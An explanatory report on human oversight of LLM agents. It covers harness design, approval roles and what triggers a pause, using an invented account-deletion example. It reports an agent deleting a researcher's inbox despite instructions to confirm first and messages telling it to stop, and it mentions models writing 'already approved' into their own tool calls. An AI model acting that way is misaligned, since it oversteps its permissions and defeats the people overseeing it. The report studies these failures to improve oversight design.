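# Human oversight of LLM agents: the roles people take and who triggers an interruption

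## How an agent works and where a person can step in

An LLM agent is a large language model that works towards a goal in repeated steps by calling software tools, for example to search a database, edit files, send emails or run commands. Because these actions have effects outside the conversation, whoever deploys an agent usually keeps a person involved to approve a plan, confirm a risky action, clear up an ambiguity or stop the run. This is called human oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does, and notes that the European Union's AI Act mandates it as a primary safeguard.

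Somebody has to judge an agent's actions while it runs, even if it was tested before release. Developers build agents to find their own sequence of steps, so nobody can list every sequence in advance. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who look only at finished output miss errors.

In an invented example, a manager tells an agent to close the company's inactive customer accounts. The agent has access to the customer database and the email system, and it plans four steps: select the inactive accounts, back up their data, notify the customers by email, and delete the accounts. Nobody has told it what "inactive" means, and a customer who has not logged in for a year may still be paying every month. Deletion is final because no one at the company can restore a working account from the backup. Partway through the third step, the emails may start going to the wrong people.

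### The agent loop

The harness is the ordinary program code around the model. It takes turns with the model, running the model's tool calls, keeping the state of the work and enforcing permissions.

1. The person gives a goal. The harness combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text to the model.
2. The model replies. The reply may contain a tool call, which is a structured request that the harness carry out one action, such as running a database query.
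3. The harness checks the call. It looks at whether the tool exists, whether the request is well formed and whether the rules permit it, and it may ask a person.
4. The harness runs the tool, or refuses to.
5. The harness adds the result or the refusal to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model, which replies again as in step 2.

In the account example, an early pass might query for every customer without a recent login. Many passes later, the model writes a call that would delete them. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents a harness of this kind, whose loop ends when the model delivers an answer instead of calling another tool. A model that never answers could loop indefinitely at growing cost, so production harnesses also cap steps, spending and time, as Zhou, Chai and colleagues explain in *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026). Joshi's desktop harness, Crewroom, has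 a cap of about 100 steps (*Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, 2026).

The model works only from what the harness sends it. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness's jobs include determining what the model sees and how results come back. This applies to a person's decisions too. If the manager explains what "inactive" means but the harness leaves the explanation out of the next request, it can't influence what the model writes next. This becomes a practical problem in long runs, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text and the harness has to replace older parts of the conversation with a summary. Joshi found a case in which a person answered by clicking an option, the harness stored the click as a tool result, and the summary dropped it. Joshi classes this as an observation that hasn't been properly tested, but it is worth checking for in long runs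 that rely on click-through answers.

### Why only the harness can hold an action back

A model can only request an action, such as deleting an account, and the harness then carries out the request or doesn't. Joshi calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision", and *SkVM* (2026) places the harness between the model and the environment because the agent has no direct contact with the outside world. *Agentao* (2026), which describes another harness, treats the separation between choosing a tool and running it as the key property of the loop. Each proposed call in Agentao carries a stable identifier, so that someone reading the records later can match the permission decision to the action and its output. Oversight fits between proposal and execution, where builders put permission checks, policy rules, validation of the arguments, or a pause for a person (*Code as Agent Harness*, 2026).

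A person setting up oversight can put a requirement in the model's instructions or in the harness, but only the harness can enforce it. "Ask before you delete anything", written into the instructions, is more text for the model to take into account. The model will probably comply, but nothing stops the deletion if it doesn't. A harness rule that blocks every delete call until a person approves it applies whatever the model writes. Zhou and colleagues describe the general move from prompt to harness as governance by explicit rules, which the software enforces at runtime. The rule has to ignore the model's own claims about permission, or the model is again deciding whether to delete. The cases Joshi tells builders to guard against include a model that writes "already approved" in the description of its call.

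The protection this separation gives depends on the harness code, which is often wrong. When Joshi applied a 30-item checklist to Crewroom, 11 items held, 14 did not and 5 were untested. One of the failed items was the rule that outright prohibitions take effect before any other layer of permission. This is one builder's assessment of one harness, with no second rater, but a builder has little reason to exaggerate such faults.

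In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the model and the surrounding software separately to find where a person's decision stops having an effect. In simulated retail cases, they gave three models 300 rejections in total, and no model carried out a forbidden action. To test the software, they replayed public workflows from n8n, a platform for chaining automated steps together, and found 59 in which they could compare the effects of "Approve" and "Reject". Four of the 59 went ahead after "Reject". Three of those did not use the person's response at all: one sent a customer reply, one queued a video and one published a social media post, whichever button the person had pressed. This is good evidence that an approval button can have no effect, but it doesn't reliably show how common the fault is, because Deng and colleagues had picked workflows with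 approval paths they could interpret.

Approved actions can also fail to run. In CrewAI, a framework for building agents, the same team found that half of the approved actions in their test matrix (336 of 672) never ran. The software recorded the approvals, but after certain pauses in parallel work it did not put the approved steps back on its schedule. None of the 672 rejected actions ran. A manager who approved the deletion in such a system could believe the accounts were gone when they still existed.

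### Five points of entry

A person can enter the loop at five points, and what they can still prevent shrinks from one to the next.

| Point of entry | What the person can examine | In the account example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The goal, the limits and the tools on offer | Whether the agent should have a deletion tool at all |
| At the plan | The intended steps, before any of them has happened | Select, back up, notify, delete |
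| Before a tool call | One exact action with its details | A delete call with a list of account numbers |
| During execution | Work in progress and the results so far | Emails going out one after another |
| After the result | A finished outcome | The selected accounts, or a record of the deletions |

Choices made before the run take little effort and are effective. For example, an agent without a deletion tool needs no later check on deletion. But somebody isn't always present when a run starts. An event or a schedule can start an agent just as a typed request can, as Ferreira (2026) notes in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*. Joshi therefore separates watched work, when a person is there to answer questions, from unwatched work. If the account clean-up starts on a schedule at three in the morning, a request for approval reaches nobody, so the company must decide beforehand whether the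 harness then waits or refuses the action.

The plan is also text, so a person can read it and catch a missing backup or a bad order of steps while everything is still reversible. But the harness checks calls, and unless somebody has written a rule that compares each call with the approved plan, the model can later request something that isn't in it.

At the tool call, the person judges the actual action, with the account numbers filled in. But in an arrangement that Joshi describes as common, calls that only read data may start before the model has finished its reply, while calls that change something or need approval wait. The person may therefore review a deletion without ever seeing the query that produced the list it was based on.

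A correction sent to the model does not reach a tool that is already running. Suppose a mailing program is working through a list when the manager notices a wrong address and types "stop emailing the business customers". Depending on its design, the harness either passes this message on with its next request to the model or holds it until the current work has ended. The program keeps sending emails in the meantime, and the harness has to end the program to stop the mailing.

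Reviewing the deletion step after it runs is too late. For other steps, builders can rearrange the work so that a person can review the result before it takes effect. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of n8n workflows, distinguishes workflows that save a model's email reply as a draft from those that send it. If the agent writes the notifications but leaves them unsent, a person can read them before any customer does.

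Zhou and colleagues sort existing practice into approval before a consequential action, review afterwards, and escalation. In escalation, the agent runs alone until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation or sensitive data, halts it. Escalation is a condition for pausing that a builder can attach to a plan or a tool call, so where the agent pauses is a separate choice from what triggers the pause.

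### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

The two main labels for these arrangements are *in the loop*, where the run waits for a person, and *on the loop*, where the run continues while a person watches and can step in. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes the on-the-loop arrangement as supervisory control, which scales better because work does not stop for each decision. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) adds *out of the loop*, for an agent that acts alone with occasional guidance. Human approval appears in 36 per cent of the agent loops in the public corpus that paper examined, mostly where actions are destructive, financial, external or in live systems.

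Authors disagree about how often an agent must wait for a person who is "in the loop". Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, use the phrase for systems in which every action requires a person. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses it for selective involvement, where the agent makes most routine decisions and people handle the exceptions. It objects that in many systems with this label, people decide and AI assists. Part of the confusion comes from the phrase's history, which Mitchell and colleagues trace to three fields: in aviation the person prevents unintended harm, in debates on autonomous weapons the person authorises consequential acts, and in machine learning the person's responses can serve as training data.

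Someone designing oversight needs more than a stricter definition. The account run could pause in three ways. The model asks whether a paying customer with no logins counts as inactive. The harness blocks a delete call until the manager approves it. The manager sees a customer's complaint and presses pause. The run waits for a person each time, so all three count as "in the loop", although the manager was only "on" it a moment before the complaint. The label doesn't show whether the manager is supplying a fact about what the company wants, granting or refusing permission, or taking back control. It also doesn't show whether the model, the harness or the manager caused the pause.

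Both concerns predate LLM agents. In a 1978 report on remote-controlled undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank studied how a human operator supervises a partly automated machine. The autonomy levels that Liu and colleagues and others now apply to agents derive from their ten-level scale of automation. In 1999, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* addressed who should act next. His scheduling assistant estimated how likely it was that the user wanted help, weighed the benefits and drawbacks, and then did nothing, asked the user or went ahead.

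A single level of automation for the whole account run would fit it badly. Copying data to a backup is harmless and deleting accounts is not, and the harness can treat each tool differently. It is more useful to start from the separate tasks that the run leaves to a person:

- approving or changing the four-step plan before work starts;
- confirming the deletion, the one step that nobody can reverse;
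- settling what "inactive" means;
- stopping or redirecting the run if the emails go to the wrong people.

The manager acts as a reviewer when checking the plan and the deletion, a collaborator when helping to decide what "inactive" means, and a commander when the emails go wrong. For each task, someone has to decide whether the model, the harness or the manager should trigger the pause.

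## Choosing the person's role: reviewer, collaborator or commander

Before deciding what should trigger a pause, a company has to know what the person will do once the agent has paused. Telling a manager to "oversee" the account clean-up leaves that open. A usable role specifies what the person may decide, when they decide it, what they must see to decide well, and what the harness does if they don't respond. The last part is easy to forget because someone is always there to respond during a demonstration.

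### What each role involves

A reviewer judges something the agent proposes or has produced, and can accept, change or reject it. The decision has to come before it takes effect, such as before the plan starts, the delete call runs or the drafted emails are sent. The reviewer needs to see exactly what they are approving and its consequences. For the deletion, that means the list of accounts, the rule that selected them and a warning that the deletion is permanent. A button marked "Proceed to step 4?" gives the reviewer nothing to judge. If the reviewer doesn't respond, the harness can send a reminder, pass the request to a colleague or cancel the step after a deadline, but it must not go ahead without an answer.

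A collaborator supplies knowledge, preferences or work that the agent lacks. In the account example, the collaborator decides whether a customer who pays but never logs in counts as inactive. The agent should ask before it queries the database, rather than just before the deletion, because the query depends on the answer. The collaborator needs to see the options and what each would change, for instance that 340 paying customers would be on the list under one definition but not the other. If nobody answers, the agent can often fall back on a cautious assumption, such as leaving paying customers out, and report that it did so. The agent shouldn't treat an answer as permission to proceed, since a manager who explains that paying customers are active hasn't agreed to the deletion of everyone else.

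A commander sets the goal and the limits, and can stop, redirect or replace the agent at any time. The agent keeps running unless the commander intervenes. The commander needs to see what the agent is doing now, what has already taken effect and what is still to come. The stop control must end any running tool and prevent the model's next turn.

That default makes the choice between reviewer and commander important. Suppose the deletion list is wrong and the manager is in a meeting. The accounts will still be there if the company relies on the manager as a reviewer, but they will be gone if it relies on the manager as a commander. When a commander is away, the only controls that still work are those set in advance, such as a limit on how many emails the agent may send in an hour.

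The four tasks from the account run fall under the roles as follows.

| Task | Main role | What the manager decides | If the manager doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | Reviewer | Whether the four steps and their order are right | No work starts |
| Confirming a critical action | Reviewer | Whether the agent may delete these particular accounts | The accounts stay |
| Settling an ambiguity | Collaborator | What "inactive" means | The agent leaves doubtful accounts out |
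| Overriding the agent in real time | Commander | Whether to stop or redirect the mailing | The emails keep going out |

These roles can overlap. A manager who reads the plan and adds a month's notice between the emails and the deletion is rejecting one plan as a reviewer and helping to write another as a collaborator. The harness should then treat the rewritten plan as a new proposal, because the change may have broken something else. For example, a backup made before the month's notice will be a month out of date when the deletion runs. A manager who stops the mailing and then corrects the address list by hand goes from commander to collaborator. A collaborator's answer can also work as a limit, for example if the manager shortens the deletion list by defining "inactive" as three years without a login.

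These overlaps do little harm as long as the person knows which decision each click makes. They become harmful when a single button covers two decisions. For example, if the manager selects "Yes, exclude paying customers" to answer a question and the harness also records this as consent to delete the others, it has recorded an approval that nobody gave.

### How published schemes divide the roles

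The field has no common framework for describing the roles people take when they make decisions with the help of language models, according to *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026), which reviewed 113 papers and sorted the arrangements into 17 recurring types. The paper also found, on clinical diagnosis cases, that the choice of arrangement can change the model's output as well as the person's part in the decision. None of the schemes discussed below uses reviewer, collaborator and commander as a set. This report groups them for convenience, because each role has a different default when nobody responds.

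The scheme closest to it is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement. The paper describes five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. The products in the table are the paper's examples, as they stood in June 2025.

| Level and user role | Who plans and acts | Control the user must have | Example |
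|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user plans; the agent helps on request or makes suggestions | Control of the plan, and a say before each action | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2, collaborator | User and agent plan together and divide the work | A way to hand control over in both directions, and a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3, consultant | The agent does most of the planning and work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Gemini Deep Research |
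| 4, approver | The agent involves the user only when it is blocked or needs a sign-off | Approval of consequential actions, on conditions the user can set | Devin |
| 5, observer | The agent makes every decision; the user can read the logs | An emergency off switch | Voyager |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The level-2 agent hits an article behind a paywall and tells the user, who decides to skip it. The level-4 agent asks for login details when it meets a login screen, and otherwise ignores articles it can't open. When it later needs a key for an analysis tool and the user doesn't have one, it changes the analysis to avoid the tool, which is a sensible default when the user can't provide what the agent needs. For the final report, the level-3 agent may ask what the user wants,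 while the level-4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it.

Feng's approver is the same role as the reviewer. The collaborator and consultant both supply what the agent lacks, but the collaborator can take over the work directly, while the consultant can only send the agent messages about it. Feng has no separate commander role. The user can intervene at every level, but has less control at higher ones. At level 2 the user can take over, at level 3 they can pause the agent and ask for changes, and at level 5 they can only switch everything off. A company that bought a level-5 agent for the account run could stop the wrong emails only by ending the whole job.

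They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. In support, they show that a developer can build all five versions with the same model, tools, computer environment and request. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out intentional actions, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

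The argument holds as a claim about what developers are free to build, and it implies that a better model is not by itself a reason to remove the reviewer from the deletion step. But the test Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy depends on capability. In this "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then with increasing help from a user until it reaches a chosen success rate. The least help that suffices determines its level. Putting a stronger model into an unchanged harness could therefore raise the agent's level without any change to the user involvement its developers designed in, which is what their definition of autonomy concerns.

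*LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists three things a person can contribute: information (such as a password, a constraint or a clarification), feedback on the agent's output, and control, meaning the authority to override, redirect or halt the agent. Information matches the collaborator role, and control matches the commander. Feedback is broader than review because it includes ratings and demonstrations, and some of it arrives after the task is over, when it can improve only later runs. Rating a completed deletion, for example, counts as feedback but not as review, because a reviewer must be able to stop the deletion before it happens.

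The same survey divides collaboration into four kinds. In delegation, the person gives instructions at the start and the agent carries them out. In supervision, the person monitors the work and corrects it as it goes, perhaps with alert thresholds. Cooperation means pooling effort towards a shared goal, and coordination means dividing and timing the work so that the parties don't interfere with each other. All four could occur in the account run. The manager gives the order (delegation) and watches the mailing (supervision). The manager and the agent might split the doubtful accounts between them (cooperation), and somebody has to make sure the agent doesn't delete an account while a salesperson is renewing it (coordination). These terms describe stretches of joint work, so a builder can't use them to decide what should happen to a single delete call.

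Other schemes put several tasks into a single role. In *A Survey on Human-AI Collaboration with Large Foundation Models*, Vats, Nizam and colleagues (2026) describe an emerging pattern they call supervisory orchestration, in which one person defines the goal, sets constraints, reviews plans, approves high-impact actions and steps in when the agent drifts. This describes many people's jobs accurately, but it combines decisions with opposite defaults. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) instead divide supervision into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing things by hand, and updating guidance for reuse. They derived the stages by watching 19 experienced developers work on their own projects with coding agents for about 40 minutes each and asking them to draw how they supervised. A developer moves among these stages within a single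 task, often looping back. Unlike a list of roles, the stages show how supervisors spend their time, including the time they spend waiting.

### What developers do in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) identifies four forms of oversight work, based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents.

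- *A priori control* takes place before the agent gets a task. Developers write standing instructions, restrict what the agent may use and list things it must never delete. Some put a lot of time into this, and others accept the default settings.
- *Co-planning* is joint work on the goal and the steps. Developers draft plans with the agent, cut the task into small pieces and sometimes write the crucial bit of code themselves.
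- *Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent's logs or written reasoning during the run and intervening if necessary.
- *Post hoc review* means checking the result, by reading the changed code or running tests. The developers talked about this form most.

A priori control is the part of a commander's role that comes in advance, and post hoc review is a reviewer's job. Co-planning combines reviewing and collaborating, as with the rewritten account plan.

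The developers rarely monitored the agent in real time. Most never set out to read its reasoning, and those who looked at logs skimmed them. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long. Even then, correcting the agent mid-run often failed. One developer's remedy was to "stop it and then update my prompt and restart all over again". Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that monitoring was rare because the developers had already split the work into small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check afterwards.

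If that explanation is right, skipping the monitoring was reasonable for those tasks, but the reason doesn't apply to the account run. A coder can discard a bad change before it reaches anyone, whereas nobody can take back an email that a customer has read. Dhanorkar and colleagues also say that longer and more complex tasks need separate study.

The developers also took shortcuts in review. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, relied on a quick look to reveal problems, and trusted the agent more in areas they didn't know. One developer said of an unfamiliar code library, "I never used it, so yes you are right!" The first shortcut is risky because an agent can depart from an approved plan. The last is worse, because developers check less carefully where they are least able to notice a mistake.

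Seventeen interviews can show that these practices exist and bring out reasons that wouldn't appear in a log of clicks, but they can't establish how common the practices are. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, and all were regular users chosen for their experience. As Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge, the four forms also partly reflect the interview questions, which asked what people did before, during and after a run. The developers were also describing their habits from memory. Park and colleagues watched people work and list monitoring as a stage, but they had shown participants an older framework with a "Monitor" stage before asking for the drawings, so its inclusion is weak evidence of how much monitoring goes on.

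Experienced people with good tools can routinely leave an agent unwatched, so a company shouldn't assume that somebody is watching just because it's their job. If the commander is the only protection against a bad mailing, the company needs to check that the commander has the screen open, or have the harness raise an alarm.

### A procedure for choosing the role

The procedure starts by listing the decisions in a run. Four questions about each decision then help determine the person's role in it. These questions are an untested working rule for thinking through the choice.

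1. **Who holds the missing knowledge?** If the answer is in a database the agent can read, no person is necessary. If it is in somebody's head, that person is a collaborator on this point, whatever their rank. If nothing is missing and the doubt is about whether the agent has done the job properly, the decision calls for a reviewer.

2. **Can anyone undo the action?** "Undo" has to mean that a named person can do it, in time and at a bearable cost. The account deletion fails that test, so it needs a reviewer beforehand. A wrong label on a customer record is easy to change back, and a later check is enough.

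3. **How fast does the agent act?** A commander can only prevent the harm that comes after they notice and react. If a mailing program sends ten emails a second and the manager needs thirty seconds to see the problem and press stop, 300 customers have had the wrong message. The company can slow the program down, or have the harness send twenty emails and hold the rest until someone has looked at them. The second arrangement turns the commander's decision into a reviewer's.

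4. **Does the person have the skill and the authority to judge?** These come apart. A database administrator may be able to see that a backup is incomplete without having any say over which customers the company keeps, and for the head of sales it may be the other way round. Someone with the knowledge but not the authority can collaborate but shouldn't approve. Someone with the authority but not the skill needs advice before deciding, or their approval is a formality.

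A plausible arrangement is most likely to fail at question 4, because the harness will accept a click from anyone with access. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an effective approver has to assess each decision as an expert in the task while keeping track of the agent's plan and earlier actions. They add that even experts rely too much on AI in work slightly outside their field. Hiring more experts is not a simple remedy either. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes human expertise as a potential bottleneck, because reading long records of an agent's reasoning and switching between contexts makes errors harder to detect. It is often easier to reduce the decision to something the approver can judge. The head of sales, who can't audit a database query, can still look through a list of the twenty largest customers due for deletion.

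*Human Tool* (2026) makes a related proposal, which is to give the model a structured profile of each person it can call on, covering their capabilities, information and authority. The model then decides when and how to involve them. The paper is right to separate information from authority, for the reason given under question 4. The profile can help the agent send a question about payments to the finance department, but the rule about who may approve a deletion still belongs in the harness.

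The four questions leave out trust because it doesn't show what a manager should delegate. A manager can trust an agent that is about to delete the wrong accounts. Trust does help predict what a manager will delegate. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) recounts earlier research in which people's willingness to hand a task to AI depended on motivation, difficulty, risk and trust, with trust the most strongly related.

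If no available person passes question 4, the company shouldn't assign the role to someone anyway. It can leave out the deletion tool and have the agent produce a list for someone to handle later. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) studied how designers and developers fit language models into their work, and found that teams often decided against using a model when they couldn't make its role clear, even where they expected it to perform well.

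### Assigning roles to decisions

The questions can have different answers for two decisions in the same run, so the role depends on the decision, not on the person or product. In the account clean-up, a finance clerk knows which customers still pay and collaborates on defining "inactive". The database administrator reviews the backup. The manager is responsible for the customer relationships and reviews the plan and the deletion list. Complaints reach the support desk first, so the support lead acts as commander during the mailing and has the stop button. In a company of three, one person might do all of this but would still make separate decisions using different information.

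Calling the manager "the human in the loop" would obscure most of these distinctions. The manager might then be asked to confirm that the backup is sound, and would probably click yes. The support lead would also have no stop button, despite being likely to hear of the problem first.

Product labels have a similar weakness. Feng and colleagues assign each product a single level, but the account agent could reasonably run its backup at level 5, ask about definitions at level 3 and need approval for deletions at level 4. A product-level label can still help buyers. Feng and colleagues propose third-party certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. A developer would have to renew the certificate after adding, say, a tool that can change a database. A buyer could learn from the certificate whether the product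 can ask for approval at all, but not which of the buyer's own employees should get the request.

Older research on automation supports considering the parts of a task separately, not just the system as a whole. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports that human performance can depend on which aspect of a task a machine takes over. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also varied their oversight with the work. One was content to let the agent "run wild" on a demo prototype, while another read and approved every line of code that other people's systems depended on.

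If a company assigns roles decision by decision, someone has to draw up the list and keep it current, and a person with several roles has to keep switching between them. Mitchell and colleagues count this among the difficulties of oversight, since users have to pursue their own goal with the agent while also granting permissions, checking its accuracy and anticipating what could go wrong. A company can reduce the burden by leaving decisions off the list when a mistake would be easy to reverse, and by stating in each request what kind of response is needed. "Do these 340 customers count as inactive? Your answer will not delete anything" takes a few seconds longer to read than a bare yes-or-no box, but the manager can see which role they are in.

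## Deciding who triggers the pause: the model or the system around it

A manager can refuse the deletion only if something stops the run before the accounts are gone. In a *model-initiated interrupt*, the model chooses to ask the person. In a *system-initiated interrupt*, a rule, classifier or monitor in the harness pauses the run, whether or not the model would have asked. In a *human-initiated interrupt*, the person stops or redirects the run without waiting for a request.

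A pause that the manager starts is easy to recognise, but pauses started by the model and by the harness can look the same on screen. In both cases, a box appears with a question and the agent waits for a click. They differ in what happens if the model skips every question and goes straight to deleting the accounts. If the box still appears, the harness is causing the pause, but if the accounts are deleted, every earlier pause depended on the model.

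A model that always asks first looks the same as a harness that always blocks, so watching the agent behave well doesn't show which one triggers the pause. Someone has to read the harness code, or send the harness a delete call with no question before it and see whether it blocks the call. Definitions of oversight often cover both kinds of pause. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, define a human-in-the-loop checkpoint as a point where execution pauses for permission, clarification or other input, without specifying what causes the pause. Their proposed design, however, places enforcement outside the agents so that the limits don't rely on any agent's self-restraint.

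### How each pause works in code

Genkit, an open-source framework from Google for building AI applications, supports both kinds of pause. Genkit's *Agent interrupts* shows a tool named `ask_user` that only asks the person a question with two to five possible answers. In the account run, a pause through this tool would go as follows.

1. The harness sends the model the conversation and the list of tools, which includes `ask_user`.
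2. The model replies with a call to `ask_user`. The call contains the question "Do paying customers who never log in count as inactive?" and the options "yes" and "no".
3. Because this tool is an interrupt, Genkit stops the loop instead of going back to the model.
4. The company's application shows the question to the manager, who picks "no".
5. The application returns "no" as the result of the tool call, and the model carries on from there.

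Genkit's *Pause generation using interrupts* explains that the model handles an interrupt like any other tool call. The model can therefore take a different step instead of asking. If it writes a database query at step 2, the manager never sees the question.

Genkit's other form is an ordinary tool that can pause itself. The documentation gives the example of a tool that runs commands on a computer, after first checking whether the command is risky and whether a person has already approved it. A deletion tool built the same way would work like this.

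1. The model calls the deletion tool with a list of 1,200 account numbers, without having asked anyone.
2. The tool's code checks the call before acting on it. It finds more than ten accounts and no approval, so it pauses the run.
3. The application shows the manager the list.
4. If the manager approves, the application restarts the same call, and this time the check lets it through. If the manager refuses, the application returns the refusal as the tool's result and the accounts stay.
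5. The model receives the result and continues.

The model has no say at step 2. It can avoid the pause only by not calling the tool.

The check can also sit outside the tool. *Interrupts*, from the documentation of another agent framework, Strands Agents, has an example similar to the account deletion. The model is told only that it deletes files older than five days, not that it should ask first. A hook, code that the harness runs at a fixed point in the loop, inspects every proposed call. If the tool is `delete_files`, the hook pauses the run and shows the person which files the call would delete. Any answer other than "y" cancels the call.

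This hook pauses only the call it matches, so when the model requests several tools at once, Strands still runs the ones that no hook has interrupted. If the account agent proposed the deletion and a batch of emails in the same reply, the emails would go out while the manager was still reading the deletion list.

### Classifying the borderline cases

An instruction such as "always ask before deleting" produces a model-initiated pause, however firmly it is worded. Oracle's *Interrupts & human-in-the-loop* describes a purchasing agent with one tool that requests human approval and another that submits a purchase order. The standing instructions require the model to always call the first before the second, but the submission tool has no check of its own, so the order goes through if the model calls it directly. A builder who copied the example could easily believe that the approval step was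 compulsory. The same framework also supports system-initiated pauses, since a developer can make a workflow stop before a named step, as Oracle shows in a separate tutorial.

When a tool pauses on its own runtime condition, as Genkit's command tool does, the pause is system-initiated because ordinary code evaluates the condition. Two mistakes can undo this. The first is to let the condition depend on the model's own claims, such as a risk label or confidence score it fills in. The second is to leave the agent another way to do the same thing. A check inside the deletion tool is useless if the agent can also delete records with a general database tool, so the check should cover every way of deleting an account.

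A separate classifier that examines each call is also system-initiated, because the model can't skip it, but the classifier can be wrong. Anthropic offers one in its coding agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the classifier reviews every tool call before it runs and looks for potentially destructive actions, such as mass file deletion. In August 2026 the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode would still not have prevented the action in 11 per cent of cases.

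A classifier doesn't necessarily involve a person either. Oracle's framework includes an optional second model that checks each tool call against a written policy. If a call fails this check, the harness rejects it and the agent plans again, without asking anyone for approval. Oracle describes this as policy enforcement, not human review. Someone buying an agent with "automatic checks" should ask whether a failed check blocks the call or sends a question to a person, and who that person would be.

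### What each trigger can detect and how it fails

| Trigger | What it can draw on | What it tends to miss | In the account example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The conversation and everything it has read during the run | Mistakes it makes without any sign of doubt, and instructions that have dropped out of the conversation | It may ask about paying customers, or may simply assume an answer |
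| A rule | Tool names, arguments, amounts and times | Anything that nobody wrote a rule for | It holds every delete call, but lets emails go to the wrong list |
| A classifier | The call, plus whatever context the builder passes to it | Harmful calls that resemble routine ones | It may flag a mass deletion, but not a small one that happens to be wrong |
| The person | Knowledge from outside the system | Whatever happens while they aren't looking | The manager stops the mailing after a customer complains |

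Unlike a fixed rule, the model can respond to things no one could have anticipated. Suppose a customer's record has a free-text note that reads "closed for renovation until spring, please keep our account". A rule that counts logins would put this customer on the list, but a model that reads the note can stop and ask.

A model can also fail to ask when clearly told to. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, describes a February 2026 case involving Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yue had told OpenClaw, an agent that can manage email, to confirm before acting. By her account, it started deleting her inbox anyway, and she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. Krebs on Security (2026) adds that her screenshots included messages ordering the agent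 to stop.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She had tried the agent on a small test inbox, where the instruction worked, and then ran it on her full one. She and others suggested that the larger inbox filled the conversation and triggered compaction, in which the harness summarises the older parts, and that the summary may have left out the instruction to ask first. The account rests on Yue's own posts, and TechCrunch could not independently verify it (*A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*), so the exact cause is uncertain. But compaction can drop instructions, and a successful small trial can't rule this out because the conversation may never get long enough for the harness to start summarising. A rule in the harness that held every delete call would have worked the same way on both inboxes.

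Models do seem to reliably obey a refusal that is still in their context. In Deng and colleagues' main test, three models faced 100 rejections each, and none took a forbidden action. The team also put models under pressure to go ahead, for example by adding an urgent deadline or leaving an earlier, broader consent in the conversation. The models obeyed all 72 rejections in these tests too. This evidence is encouraging but limited. With only 100 rejections per model in the main test, a model's true failure rate could still be as high as about 3.7 per cent. The team supplied the full history every time, so the tests didn't cover compaction. And because a script supplied the decisions, the tests didn't show whether models would have asked for approval themselves.

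The same study found that models can also ask too much. They left seven of 300 approved tasks unfinished, and in at least four of those the model asked for confirmation again, sometimes for a step the person had already approved. One of these repeat questions was reasonable, because the model had found a price difference the person might not have known about. In a larger set of 3,300 approvals, about 2 per cent remained unfinished. Restating exactly which action the person had approved raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150 on a matched set of tasks, but the improvement came from too few distinct tasks to be statistically convincing.

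A rule that pauses calls to the deletion tool will pause every call, even when the model's output shows no uncertainty. But it applies only to what it specifies. The Strands hook compares the tool's name with `delete_files`, so it won't pause calls to a tool named `purge_records` that a developer adds later.

Builders can reverse this default. Strands Agents also has a ready-made handler that asks for approval unless the tool is on an allowed list or the person has already chosen to trust it. A new, unlisted tool therefore causes a pause. The drawback is more requests, including many for harmless tools that nobody has added to the list yet.

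Trust settings also create gaps in oversight. In one version of the Strands example, a person can answer "t" for trust instead of "y". The harness stores that answer and lets later deletions run without asking, whatever files they involve. A manager who chose "trust" after checking a list of ten test accounts would have approved the next list unseen, even if it contained 1,200 customers. Limiting the trust to a maximum number of accounts or to a specific list would be safer.

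A system-initiated pause also needs software that acts on the person's answer. Besides the lost approvals in CrewAI, Deng and colleagues found a fault in Google's Agent Development Kit, another framework. When a person approved two cancellations proposed by an agent, the framework carried out only one if both approvals arrived in a single message. This happened in all three tasks tested, with each of the three models. When the approvals arrived separately, both cancellations went ahead. The model's proposals were the same in each case, so a better model would not have fixed the problem.

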